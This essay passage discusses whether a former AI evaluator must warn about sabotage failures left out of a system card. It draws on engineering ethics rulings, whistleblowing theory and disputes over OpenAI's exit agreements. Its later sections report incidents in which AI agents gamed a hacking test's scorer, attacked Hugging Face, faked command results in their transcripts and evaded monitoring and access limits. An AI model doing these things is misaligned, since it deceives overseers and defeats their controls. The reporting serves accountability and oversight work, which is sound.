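NSPE's Board of Ethical Review publishes opinions on how the code applies to specific situations. In Case 89-7, *Duty To Report Safety Violations*, a client selling an occupied 60-year-old apartment building hired an engineer to check its structure, on the understanding that the report would stay confidential. The structure was sound, but the client confided that the electrical and mechanical systems violated the applicable standards. The engineer was not an expert in either field, but he realised that the faults could injure the occupants and told the client so. He mentioned the conversation briefly in his report and told nobody else.

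The board acknowledged that clause III.4 has no exception for danger, but argued that engineers should not read any clause in isolation. Clause II.1.c makes an exception for disclosures that the code requires, and the board considered clause II.1.a such a requirement because the code describes public safety as "paramount". On this reading, an engineer's duty to protect the public releases them from the duty of confidence to that extent. The board concluded in 1989 that the engineer in the case had acted unethically by not reporting the violations to the public authorities.

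This ruling helps the evaluator in two ways. First, the engineer's evidence was no better than her memory, because he had not tested the wiring himself and knew about it only from the client. Second, nobody had exactly overruled his judgement. He had pointed out a danger, and the client had no plans to repair anything. If that triggers clause II.1.a, so does a company's failure to act on her report, provided the danger is serious enough.

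In Case 90-5, a year later, NSPE's board extended the duty to include warning the people in danger. Tenants were suing their landlord over defects that affected the use of their building but not its safety. The landlord's lawyer hired an engineer as an expert witness, and he found structural defects that he believed to be an immediate threat to the tenants. The lawyer told him to keep this confidential because it was part of a lawsuit, and he complied. The board held that he should have told both the tenants and the public authorities. Of these rulings, this one comes closest to requiring a public warning, but the tenants were a limited group whom the engineer could identify, and they could move out.

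The closest parallel to the evaluator's situation is an older case, which NSPE's board restated 45 years later. A client told its engineer not to file a written report, paid him and ended the contract. The engineer then learned that the client had presented data at a public hearing showing that it complied with the rules. The board found a clear risk to the public and a clear duty to report. In both cases, the work had ended and the public had heard a more favourable account than the engineer or evaluator could give.

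NSPE's board does not always favour disclosure. It held that an engineer who inspected a house for a prospective buyer acted unethically by sending a copy of his report to the estate agent, even though he meant no harm and had found only minor faults. In a case that involved an apparent legal violation but no danger to the public, the board decided that an engineer had broken the code by reporting his employer, and was troubled that he had not considered less adversarial options. In another case, it observed that the obligation to the public overrides others in virtually every circumstance, but that the imminence of the danger also matters in practice. An evaluator who misjudges how dangerous a result is may therefore break the code, either by disclosing a harmless result or by keeping quiet about a dangerous one.

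In the cases about dangerous buildings, an official who received a tip about bad wiring could send an inspector to compare it with a written standard, and could drop the matter if the engineer was wrong. This makes a duty to report easy to accept, because a mistaken report does little damage and a correct one can lead to repairs. For the 9 failures, an official would need the company's logs and would have no written standard to compare them with. The board's reasoning still supports a duty to tell someone, but it gives much weaker support for telling the press, because newspaper readers can't get the logs and can't avoid the danger as tenants could by moving out.

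### The California opinion

In 1985, a California state senator asked the attorney general a similar legal question, about a registered engineer who finds that a building violates structural standards and that its occupants are at imminent risk of serious injury. The owner refuses to repair the building and wants the findings kept confidential. Van de Kamp and Da Vigo (1985), in *Opinion No. 85-208*, answered that the engineer has a legal duty to warn the occupants if they are identifiable. If that is not feasible, the engineer must notify the local building officials or another appropriate authority. The codes, by contrast, usually put the authorities first and may not mention the people at risk.

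The two lawyers found the duty in the law of negligence. A person who did not create a danger normally has no legal duty to protect others from it, but a special relationship with the dangerous person or the potential victim can create that duty. The lawyers found no statute that required engineers to report such defects, although California had similar laws for other groups, and no criminal provision that covered the engineer's silence. They also doubted that the silence breached the duties attached to registration, a breach for which the state board could suspend or revoke an engineer's certificate.

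Their main precedent was *Tarasoff*, a 1976 case about a psychotherapist whose patient had revealed that he intended to kill a particular person. California's Supreme Court held that a therapist in this position must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, which may require warning them. Van de Kamp and Da Vigo thought the engineer was in a similar position because he had specific knowledge of an imminent risk of serious injury.

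The evaluator would struggle to use this argument. In another case discussed in the opinion, a county released a young offender who had said he would kill a child in the neighbourhood, without naming one. He killed a child within 24 hours of his release. The court found no duty to warn because there was no readily identifiable target. The people whom sabotaged software might hurt are more like the children of that neighbourhood than the occupants of a building. A 9% failure rate in a test also falls far short of an imminent risk of serious injury. And courts can decline to follow an attorney general's opinion, because it is only advice.

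### Complicity after leaving

There is another way to argue that the evaluator must warn, which relies on her part in the company's work instead of her profession. The philosopher Michael Davis, in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996), objected that standard theories fit the facts of whistleblowing badly. He observed that whistleblowers are usually deeply involved in the activity they reveal. In a passage quoted in Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing*, he suggests that their obligation comes from complicity in wrongdoing and not from an ability to prevent harm. On his theory, a person must reveal what she knows to the public, or to a suitable representative of the public, when all of the following are true:

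1. What she would reveal comes from her work for an organisation.
2. She is a voluntary member of that organisation.
3. She believes that the organisation, though legitimate, is engaged in serious moral wrongdoing.
4. She believes that her work for it will contribute to the wrong, more or less directly, if she does not publicly reveal what she knows.
5. She is justified in believing both of these things.
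6. Both beliefs are true.

Much of this fits the evaluator's case. She learned about the long runs at work, and she joined the company freely. She does not need documents, because the theory requires her beliefs to be justified, not that she can convince anyone else. She also does not have to show that a warning would prevent harm, which helps when outsiders may be unable to act on it. A report to a regulator might be enough, since a regulator could count as a representative of the public.

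It is less clear that the company has done serious moral wrong. It has done so if it left out the long runs to make the model look safer, but perhaps not if it sincerely thought they were a poor test. The duty also requires that her beliefs be true, so she may have no duty at all if the long runs used an earlier version of the model and the company repaired the fault before release. She cannot find out from outside the company whether this happened.

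The biggest obstacle is that the evaluator has left the organisation and no longer does any work that could contribute to a wrong. According to a summary on CIO Wiki, the theory covers only people currently inside a firm, so nobody can blow the whistle on a company after leaving it. On this reading, the evaluator's duty ended when she left, although the system card stayed online and its readers were no better informed. A company could also end an employee's duty by dismissing her.

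A looser reading avoids this result by allowing that finished work can continue to contribute to a wrong. If the evaluator designed the test, or wrote the sentence about 2 failures in 1,000 runs, people who consult the card are still relying on her work. If she only heard about the long runs from colleagues, she contributed little, and complicity gives her little reason to speak. This reading drops Davis's condition of current membership but keeps the plausible part of the theory, which is that complicity is troubling because of what a person's work does to other people. Leaving the job does not end those effects.

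Similarly, clause 1.2 of ACM's code obliges the people responsible for unintended harm to undo or mitigate it as far as possible, with no exception for those who have changed jobs. For an evaluator who helped to produce the card, this may be a firmer basis for a duty than Davis's theory. It also suggests a modest first step, asking the company to correct the sentence she worked on.

### Parnas and the software that nobody could test

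In 1985, the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel that advised the US government on computing for its planned missile-defence system, and publicly explained why. He argued that even insiders could not test the software under real conditions before an actual attack, so no amount of earlier testing could justify relying on it.

Parnas was in a better position than the evaluator, because other computer scientists could assess his argument without trusting him or seeing anything secret. Her claim rests on a number that only the company can confirm. But she could make part of her case as he did, by pointing out that a sabotage rate means little unless the developer reports how long the runs lasted. Readers can see that the card omits this. NSPE's clause II.3.b allows engineers to express technical opinions publicly if they know the facts and are competent in the subject. Under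 ACM's clause 2.7, computing professionals should address misleading information about computing.

This kind of warning is weaker than the one she would like to give, since it applies equally to a developer that ran every test to full length and forgot to say so. The company might also object that a former evaluator who raises this question in public is hinting at the answer, and her non-disparagement clause may forbid the criticism. Still, the warning would give outsiders a useful question to put to the company, and they would not have to take her word for anything.

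### Researchers without a licence

An obvious objection to relying on these codes is that most AI researchers have no engineering licence, and no professional body can stop them from working. ACM's enforcement procedure includes an inquiry, a possible hearing before its council or a panel of three, and an appeal, but an evaluator who never joined ACM has no membership to lose. If nobody can discipline her for keeping quiet, calling her silence a breach of professional duty may seem meaningless.

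The usual reply is that a code can describe a moral duty that it cannot enforce. The Software Engineering Code takes this position. It bases its obligations on the engineer's "humanity" and on the special care owed to people affected by the work, and it applies them to anyone who claims to be a software engineer. Van de Kamp and Da Vigo also support the reply, though they wrote about registered engineers. They doubted that registration created the duty to warn, and looked instead at the care the engineer owed "as an individual human being".

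NSPE's board gave two reasons for the engineer's duty in Case 90-5. One was that the state licenses engineers, which does not apply to the evaluator. The other was that engineers understand technical dangers much better than the public does. This second reason applies to her at least as strongly, because readers of a system card cannot hire anyone to examine the long runs, whereas the tenants could have hired their own engineer.

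The reply weakens the codes in another way. If a code only describes duties that people have anyway, its exact wording cannot settle a dispute. ACM's rule that confidential details may go only to appropriate authorities does not bind an evaluator merely because ACM adopted it, and neither does IEEE's broader duty to disclose. In her letter introducing the 2018 code, ACM's president described it as "a contract among ourselves as professionals", and the evaluator may never have joined that contract. The codes still carry weight where all four agree that public safety comes first and that a professional who knows of a serious danger must tell someone who can deal with it, because a person can see the force of that without belonging to a professional body. Whether to tell a regulator or a newspaper requires a separate argument.

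Without a strong professional body, the evaluator can also expect less support in return for warning the public. Salvador Castro, a medical electronics engineer at Air-Shields, discovered a serious design flaw in one of the company's infant incubators. It was cheap and easy to fix, but the company chose not to. When Castro threatened to tell the Food and Drug Administration, Air-Shields fired him. According to *Engineering Ethics*, an IEEE society investigated the case, gave him an award in 2001 and promised to file a brief supporting his lawsuit. This was more help than many whistleblowers get, but it came after he had lost his job. IEEE's code now commits members not to retaliate against people who report violations, and the Software Engineering Code forbids managers to punish anyone for expressing ethical concerns about a project, but neither code binds employers.

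## The view that there is a right to warn but no general duty

The four codes largely ignore how warning others can harm the person who does it. Defenders of a right to warn think this harm matters so much that nobody can demand that the former evaluator risk her savings or career, though she may choose to. The main weakness of this view is that the public may never hear about a danger that only insiders know about.

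### De George's five conditions

De George separated permission to warn from a duty to warn. He was writing about engineers at Ford, whose Pinto had a dangerously placed fuel tank, and he disliked the growing habit of treating engineers as moral heroes. Lee, in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, quotes the rule of thumb he proposed. Engineers and other workers in large corporations may go public with information about the safety of a product if:

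1. the product will do serious and considerable harm;
2. they have made their concerns known to their superiors; and
3. having got no satisfaction from their immediate superiors, they have exhausted the channels within the corporation, including the board of directors.

They have a moral obligation to go public only if two further conditions hold:

4. they have documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that they are right and the company's policy is wrong; and
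5. there is strong evidence that making the information public will in fact prevent the harm.

De George later relaxed the last of these. *Exercise Resources (Hughes Obligatory)*, a set of teaching materials, summarises a 1990 version that requires only a reasonable chance of success. Under the older wording the duty would hardly ever arise, because almost nobody can have strong evidence in advance that a newspaper story will make a company withdraw a model.

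The evaluator might meet the first three conditions. A model that secretly damages engineering work could do serious harm, although a rate in a test does not prove that it will. Conditions 2 and 3 assume that she still has superiors, but she can meet them if she objected before she left or if she writes to the company and its board now. If the company gives former employees no channel, it has little ground to object that she failed to exhaust it. But she has no documents, which is a serious problem when outsiders cannot test her claim, and a newspaper story might achieve nothing. On De George's theory, she is therefore permitted but not obliged to warn the public.

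De George permits a public warning only if the first three conditions are met. On his view, an evaluator may not go to a newspaper before she has raised her concern with the company.

### Sacrifices that nobody may demand

De George's reasons for stopping short of a duty are mainly about evidence and results. Many people would instead say that warning demands too much of the former employee. Philosophers call an act supererogatory if it is good but goes beyond what duty requires. A passer-by who can pull a child out of a shallow pond must do it, even if it ruins his shoes. If he would probably drown in the attempt, onlookers may admire him for trying but cannot blame him if he doesn't.

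CIO Wiki states the general rule that people need not make huge personal sacrifices for others' interests, even important ones. Ethics Sage's *When should you blow the whistle* states the complementary obligation to prevent serious harm to others when doing so requires little sacrifice. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022) also gives the harsh treatment of whistleblowers as a reason one might hesitate to call whistleblowing obligatory.

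The argument from cost and De George's conditions can give opposite answers. Suppose the evaluator had copied the logs, and publishing them would almost certainly lead to a repair but would also ruin her. She would meet all five conditions listed above and so have a duty to speak, but the argument from cost would excuse her. Now suppose she has no documents but is retired, owns no equity and has nothing to fear. The argument from cost would not excuse her, but De George's conditions would, because she has no documents. He seems to have noticed the problem, because in a later wording that Ethics Sage reports, the chance of success must also be worth the risk to the whistleblower.

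Bouville (2007), in *Whistle-blowing and morality*, argues against treating the sacrifice a whistleblower makes as a duty. He thinks that professional codes treat employees as "mere vectors for duty", and that people who praise whistleblowers as heroes while calling whistleblowing mandatory contradict themselves, since a hero does more than duty requires. In reply to people who would blame an employee for keeping quiet, he claims that they could save more lives than any whistleblower has by selling their house, car and everything else they own and sending the money to people who are starving, yet nobody does this.

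The test helps prevent easy blame, but it proves less than Bouville suggests. Anyone can give money to the starving at any time, as he says himself, but perhaps only five people know about the long runs. A duty to rescue is usually stronger for one of the few people able to help, and the evaluator also accepted a salary to look for this kind of danger. What she stands to lose by warning can limit her duty without removing it. Nobody has a convincing way to say where that limit lies, and Bouville would probably answer that this is why she must choose and take responsibility for her choice.

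Bouville is equally critical of a common compromise, the view that whistleblowing is a duty but that a person's obligations to her family can override it. He calls this bad faith because it disguises her own interest as a duty to somebody else. That seems too harsh, since an evaluator whose children depend on her income does have an obligation to them. But she can invoke it whenever she likes, so the compromise gives her little guidance.

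### Kokotajlo's refusal

In 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements forbade departing employees to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed, according to reporting by the journalist Kelsey Piper quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Anyone who refused to sign risked losing vested equity. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the termination documents expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer.

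Daniel Kokotajlo spent two years on OpenAI's governance and safety teams, working mostly on forecasting. He resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign. According to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, he said the next month that the equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth, and news outlets put its value at between $1.7 million and $2 million. He explained that he wanted to stay free to criticise the company, though he added, "I'm not sure what I'd want to say yet".

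He was therefore paying for permission to speak, and did not have a particular warning in mind. The permission was only partial, because the confidentiality agreement he signed when he joined still bound him.

Vox published Piper's investigation on 17 May. The next day Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said that he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Days later, Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reported that leaked documents carried the signatures of Altman and other senior executives. Altman may have signed them without reading them closely, so his signature does not quite prove that he knew about the provision, but it makes ignorance a poor excuse.

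Altman also said that OpenAI had never used the provision, Getahun reports in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*. This may well be true, but the company had little need to use it. AIWI cites an estimate on the forum LessWrong that more than 500 people may have signed. Those who signed could not tell anyone what they had agreed to, and the agreements became public only after somebody refused to sign.

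OpenAI then wrote to its former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not they had signed. It promised to drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit agreements and to release people from existing ones, except where the obligation was mutual. VentureBeat reported in June that Kokotajlo had chosen to give up his equity, but under these terms he would have kept it, so he apparently risked it without losing it. AIWI counts five former employees who have said publicly that OpenAI released them, though others may have had no reason to announce it.

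The retreat did not bind other companies. Anthropic said in July that it had been removing similar terms from its severance agreements since the start of June and would not enforce the old ones. At Google DeepMind, by contrast, Andreas Kirsch signed the lifetime clause in 2024 and objected to it two years later.

### Four requests to the companies

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking AI companies to commit to four principles. Seven signed by name, including Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton and Ramana Kumar, and six people from OpenAI signed anonymously. Saunders, one of the signatories, explained what kind of information each principle covers in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*.

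| What the company would commit to | Information covered, according to Saunders | What the invented evaluator could do |
|---|---|---|
| No agreements against criticism over risks, and no retaliation through vested equity | Public facts and personal opinions | Call the system card careless |
| A verifiably anonymous process that reaches the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation | Confidential information related to a concern | Report the 9 failures to all of them without giving her name |
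| A culture of open criticism, including criticism in public | Confidential information, except trade secrets and other intellectual property | Tell a newspaper that the team stopped the 1,000 runs early |
| No retaliation for publishing confidential information about risks after other processes have failed | All confidential information related to a concern | Publish the 9 failures with whatever detail the warning needs |

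The signatories accept protection for trade secrets, and they want people to avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily even after other processes have failed. Saunders defines a trade secret as information about how a company's systems work that a competitor could use to copy them. This excludes internal discussions and information about safety systems that gives the company no competitive advantage. By this definition, the 9 failures are confidential but not a trade secret. But a company could define the term more broadly, and the signatories do not explain who would settle the disagreement.

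Saunders also gives the example of an employee called Eve, who reports a concern through the anonymous process, hears nothing within a 30-day deadline, and then talks to a reporter while revealing as little as possible. He approves of this, but would disapprove if she skipped the process and posted an angry message containing intellectual property.

The signatories ask for more freedom than De George allows. He wants a worker to exhaust the company's own channels before going public, while they want to be free to go public until there is a process that also reaches regulators and an independent organisation. In its reply, reported in Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*, OpenAI pointed to its anonymous hotline and to a safety committee led by board members and the company's safety leaders. An employee who had tried both and then the full board might satisfy De George's third condition, but these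 channels were not the process the signatories had described.

None of the four principles obliges an employee to warn anyone. The signatories describe current and former employees of AI companies as "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public", which could easily begin an argument for a duty, but they use it only to argue that companies should let people speak. This is understandable, since four of them still worked at OpenAI and had withheld their names. If they had argued for a duty, they would have been telling their colleagues to take a risk that they had reduced for themselves.

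### Did the signatories say too little?

Some readers thought the signatories should have talked about the dangers instead of their contracts. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that the allegations were thin. Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the *New York Times* article about the letter concerned Microsoft, which some employees thought had added an updated GPT-4 to its Bing search engine before testing it properly. Microsoft denied this. Hammond, who directs a centre for the safety of machine intelligence at Northwestern University, was harsher in *The Open Letter*. He found it baffling that people who feared serious harm to society would worry about "a piece of paper they signed". He conceded that they might lose everything by speaking, but thought they should do it anyway.

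One reply, which Platformer acknowledged, is that contracts kept the details out of the letter. The non-disparagement clauses were a weaker excuse by June, because OpenAI had promised in May to release former employees from most of them. But the confidentiality agreements remained, and they covered the facts that only an insider could supply. The letter does mention the dangers Hammond wanted to read about, such as misinformation and loss of control, but a professor with no inside knowledge could have written about them at length.

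The contracts do not explain everything, because they did not stop anyone from making a general argument. On the day the letter came out, Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had dismissed that spring, published 165 pages on where he thought AI was heading, and Platformer preferred this to the letter. Platformer also complained that the signatories said little about what safe development would look like in practice, which they could have discussed without revealing secrets. The signatories could answer that they were asking for the rules to change, and that they should not have to reveal what they are forbidden to say in order to ask for permission to say it.

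Hammond's demand for courage is harder to judge. If there is no general duty, he may admire people who risk everything but cannot blame those who don't. Yet the signatories had mentioned human extinction as a possible result, and $2 million is little by comparison. If one of them had known a fact that would prevent a catastrophe, the cost would have been a poor excuse for keeping it secret, but nothing suggests that any of them did. Former employees who have only a general fear that a company is reckless have nothing so decisive to reveal, so it is much harder to require a ruinous sacrifice of them.

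### What whistleblowers have paid

Whether a warning is too much to ask depends partly on what usually happens to people who give one. Bouville reports the results of a 1999 study in which Rothschild and Miethe interviewed whistleblowers. Two thirds had lost their jobs or had to retire, and faced blacklisting in their field. Two thirds had severe financial problems, 84% had severe depression or anxiety, more than two thirds had declining physical health, and more than half had family trouble.

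These alarming figures are averages over people who had already become whistleblowers and were willing to talk about it. An employee whose manager thanked her and fixed the fault may never have thought of herself as a whistleblower. The scholar C. Fred Alford, whom Bouville quotes, even defines whistleblowers by the retaliation they receive, which makes the rate of retaliation 100% however well companies behave. The percentages also cannot show how much of the depression or family trouble would have occurred anyway. Many of the losses began with a dismissal, which a former employee need not fear, though she may struggle to find her next job.

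Evidence about AI workers consists largely of individual cases. AIWI reviewed more than 70 and published 22, of which 6 involve named people at AI and other large technology companies. Three of these six people founded organisations, and one still works for the company where they raised the concern. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, won two legal cases and about £10,000 in compensation but is still unemployed. The company changed something in all six cases. These cases are weak evidence of the usual chance of success, because a case that changed nothing is less likely to become well known.

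The people who signed the 2024 letter under their own names have mostly done well. According to AIWI, Neel Nanda still leads a research team at Google DeepMind, Saunders and Daniel Ziegler work at Anthropic, and Hilton and Kokotajlo run research organisations. They have fared far better than the whistleblowers in the 1999 study, and their experience suggests that criticism alone need not end a career in AI. But they signed as a group, they had skills that other employers wanted, and the letter revealed no confidential test results. An evaluator who published a confidential failure rate on her own could not safely expect the same outcome.

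The invented evaluator could try to stay anonymous. AIWI's other 16 cases are all anonymous disclosures to journalists between March 2025 and February 2026. In one of them, insiders said that OpenAI had cut safety evaluations of its main models from months to days and had tested earlier versions than the ones it released. This is close to what she knows. AIWI did not ask the companies for their side, so the cases show only what insiders alleged.

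Anonymity reduces the risk to a person who gives a warning but does not remove it. In another of the 16 cases, OpenAI's security team reportedly connected a version of ChatGPT to internal messages, email and documents so that it could compare leaked stories with those records and identify which employees had access to the information. Even without software, a company may be able to guess the source if five people knew about the long runs and one of them has recently resigned.

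### If nobody uses the right

The view is hardest to defend when only insiders can know that a safety claim is misleading. A right to warn protects the insiders who hold it, but it does not guarantee that anyone will hear a warning. Each insider may have a good reason to keep quiet, and if they all do, readers of the system card are no better off than if the company had forbidden everyone to speak.

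Kokotajlo's case is weak evidence against this worry. A single refusal exposed the exit agreements, but hundreds of people had seen them. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 1 in 500 chance of revealing it, independently of the others. This rate is roughly one refusal among the 500 people who may have signed. With 500 people, the chance that at least one of them speaks is 1 − (499/500)⁵⁰⁰, or about 63%. With five people, it is about 1%. One case cannot establish the true rate, and colleagues influence each other, but a fact known only to a small evaluation team is much less likely to come out than a contract that the company gives to everyone who leaves.

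Defenders can answer that this is a reason to make warning less risky. If better protection raised each person's chance of speaking to 20%, the chance that at least one of the five spoke would be about 67%. False alarms would also increase, for the same reason. Saunders suggests that an independent organisation could collect concerns confidentially and announce, without giving details, that it had received several about a particular issue. The public would then learn that something might be wrong even if no insider was willing to speak publicly.

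Permission to criticise is unlikely to be enough by itself. After OpenAI mostly gave up its non-disparagement clauses, Kokotajlo and Saunders both criticised the company openly, and Saunders told the US Senate in September 2024 that AI companies were racing ahead without knowing how to make advanced systems safe. The later allegation about shortened evaluations came from anonymous insiders. Although these are only a few cases, they are consistent with OpenAI having kept its confidentiality agreements.

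Making warnings less risky also creates a difficulty for the view. Its main reason for denying a duty is that warning requires too great a sacrifice, so the case for a duty grows as the sacrifice shrinks. An evaluator whose former employer had accepted all four principles could report the 9 failures anonymously to a regulator, at little risk to her money or career, and it would be hard to explain why she would be free not to. Defenders do best to accept this and say that her duty depends on how much she would have to sacrifice. She might then have a duty to send the anonymous report, but still be free to refuse a newspaper interview that could cost her $2 million.

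## The view that developers and outside evaluators carry the duty

If the public can learn about the 9 failures only because a former employee risks her savings to describe them, the arrangements for checking safety claims have already failed. People who hold this view put the duty on the company that published the claim. They think it should have to show its evidence to outside evaluators who could find the claim false. The view is right about who should act first, but the checks it relies on are new and mostly voluntary, and they work much better when an insider has told the evaluator what to ask for.

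### Who should have to prove what

The developer in the invented case chose to publish the figure of 2 failures in 1,000 runs, and it gains customers if people believe the figure. It also has the logs, so it can easily support the figure, while a former employee without documents cannot refute it. These are good reasons to put the burden of proof on the developer. Critics cited in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) compare the present arrangement, in which AI companies write their own rules, to letting drug companies sell medicines without a regulator's approval.

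It matters what the developer would have to prove, because nobody can currently prove that a frontier model is safe in general. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is hard to make sure that results "tell us much outside of the specific settings" of a test. If companies had to prove safety before publishing anything, they might publish less.

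Under a narrower burden, the developer would have to show that a published claim fairly describes the tests behind it. It could do this by publishing the result of the 100 long runs next to that of the 1,000 short ones. That would answer the former evaluator, whose complaint is about an omission.

### What Adler and Robinson disclosed

Two former OpenAI employees have argued for remedies of this kind. Steven Adler, who led the company's product safety team in 2021, wrote an essay for the *New York Times* in October 2025, which the Indian newspaper DT Next reprinted as *Moral hazard*. Sam Altman had just announced that OpenAI had mitigated the mental-health problems affecting ChatGPT users and would allow erotica for verified adults, and Adler wanted the company to prove that it had mitigated them.

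Adler did disclose some history. In 2021, his team found that a customer's role-playing game was using OpenAI's models to produce sexual stories, some involving children. One analysis classed more than 30% of players' conversations as explicitly lewd, and OpenAI banned erotic uses after months of debate. Adler therefore knew the subject, but he had left OpenAI about a year before Altman's announcement and did not claim to know whether the new safeguards worked.

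Adler's main argument did not depend on inside knowledge. OpenAI had published figures that week on how many users showed signs of suicidal thoughts or psychosis, but no earlier figures for comparison, so readers could not tell whether anything had improved. He proposed regular reports, perhaps every quarter, like those that YouTube, Meta and Reddit publish on other safety matters. In remarks quoted by GMX, he asked what ordinary people could do except "take the AI companies at their word".

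OpenAI told Fortune (2025) that it was building an age-prediction system that would treat users as under 18 when their age was uncertain. This might keep erotica away from children, but Adler had asked whether vulnerable users were any safer. A few earlier figures for comparison would have answered him better, though readers would still have had to trust OpenAI's own count. Regular reports make a claim easier to question, but they do not let outsiders verify it. Adler accepted that laws might be needed too.

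David Robinson's position was closer to the invented evaluator's. He led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team and resigned around the start of October 2026. He would know better than most people what OpenAI's safety reports leave out. According to *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר* in the Israeli newspaper Globes, he oversaw the reports for 12 major launches and led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework, which sets out how OpenAI assesses and manages severe risks.

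Press accounts of Robinson's essay in *The Atlantic* mention no unpublished test result. He relied on incidents that the companies had already reported, including the attack on Hugging Face and a later failure at OpenAI, in which a model in training got round the limits on its internet access. The monitoring system alerted staff but failed to shut the model down automatically. Robinson also relied on his own judgement from more than three years inside the company. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that he thought his former colleagues smart and hard-working, but believed the company was "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed". Outsiders cannot tell whether he knew of nothing worse than the public incidents or knew of something worse that his confidentiality agreement stopped him from describing.

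Robinson wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power and aviation, where several layers of protection stop a single fault or human error from causing a disaster. Two safeguards that each fail once in 100 times will both fail only once in 10,000 times if their failures are independent, but the second adds almost no protection if one engineer's mistake can disable both. Robinson blamed OpenAI's habit of releasing systems and fixing problems as they appear, and according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he wrote about culture rather than regulation. But nuclear plants also have government inspectors, and without something similar, the public would have to take an AI company's word that its safeguards existed. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, improving live monitoring and working more with outside testers.

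Both men could make their case without revealing a confidential test result, which kept their legal risk fairly low. It also meant that neither gave outsiders a new fact they could use to check a particular safety claim.

### How an outside evaluator could check her claim

An outside evaluator could go further by repeating the work the former employee remembers. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the fullest public example of such a check, an investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI in three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no payment, but OpenAI supplied about $400,000 worth of free use of its models for the analysis.

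*Access to records.* In the invented case, the former evaluator would tell the outside evaluator to ask for every sabotage run, including any that ran to full length, and for the version of the model used in each. Without her tip, the outsider might ask only about the 1,000 runs in the system card. The logs would show whether the team had stopped those runs early and whether the 100 long ones used an older model. At OpenAI, the investigators received about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had posted for one another. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could request more data, and they questioned nine of its researchers.

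A company that picks which transcripts an outside evaluator reads can leave out the failures. Suppose 9 of 100 long runs are failures and the evaluator has time to read only 30. She has about a 97% chance of seeing at least one failure if she draws the 30 at random, but she may see none if the company chooses them.

OpenAI first gave its investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the limits of this set, OpenAI provided 1,196 from a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board in the relevant week. Wijk and colleagues then tested how complete the transcripts were by drawing 100 messages at random and trying to find the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of activity on the board. The messages also came from OpenAI, so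 the test was not fully independent, but it was much better than accepting the company's description of its own search.

Old records cannot show whether the released model still sabotages work. To find out, the outside evaluator would run the test again at full length. A hundred new runs would be enough to distinguish a true failure rate of 9% from one of 0.2%. The chance of at least 3 failures is over 99% at the higher rate and about 0.1% at the lower. The investigators at OpenAI could not repeat tests on the main model involved in the attack. About 95% of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had deactivated and which it said its own researchers could not use either. According to The Decoder, METR had proposed that outside investigators should be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data.

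An outside evaluator's result helps the public only if the evaluator can publish it. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, and it limited them to 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, although their private version contained more than 100. In return, the investigators could state at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it, so readers knew roughly how much to worry about the gaps. In the invented case, the outside evaluator could leave out every sabotage task and still publish the number of runs, their length and the number of failures.

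By this point, nobody would have to rely on the former employee's memory. If the new runs failed about 9% of the time, she would not need documents to support her claim. If they hardly ever failed, she would have been wrong about the released model, but she would not have caused a public false alarm.

### What the investigation left open

The investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Its developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into in the required way. Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

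Some of the agents also learned to fake the results of commands in their own transcripts. The investigators found this in at least 96 of the transcripts they had, or about 7%. All the cases they noticed were small and obvious experiments, though they could not rule out better-hidden ones. This complicates the first step, because an evaluator with full access to the logs may still have to ask whether the model has tampered with them.

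The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it, even though copies of the same model made up about 5% of the attackers. Sol made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents whose transcripts it was reading. The investigators could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

The agreed scope was also narrow. OpenAI set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July, and the parties agreed on seven questions about the agents and their behaviour. The investigators did not examine earlier incidents in training, the agents' later breach of OpenAI's own infrastructure, or whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. They also did not check OpenAI's own report, which appeared the same day, as Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Their work provides good evidence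 of what the agents did in one week of July, but little evidence about whether the company's safeguards are adequate, which is the kind of claim a former safety employee is most likely to dispute.

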